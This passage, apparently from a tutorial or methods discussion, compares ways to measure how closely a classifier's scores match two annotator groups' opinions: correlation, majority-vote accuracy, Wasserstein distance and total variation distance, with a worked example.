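| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.46 | A | Do the scores rank posts as the group does? |
| Accuracy against majority vote | 75% | 100% | B | Would a cut-off of 0.5 give the decisions most members want? |

Wasserstein distance would match the first row here. If the groups used a rating scale, it would also account for how many steps separate the answers. The replacement test would show whether the classifier's decisions preserve the agreement within each group.

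Average total variation distance is the most direct measure for a claim that a classifier's scores match one group's opinions more closely than another's. But it cannot show that the classifier's errors need different corrections for the two groups. Subtracting 0.20 from every score would make the classifier match group A's opinions exactly. The same change would raise the average distance for group B from 0.11 to 0.21, because the original scores differ from group B's opinions on only one post.
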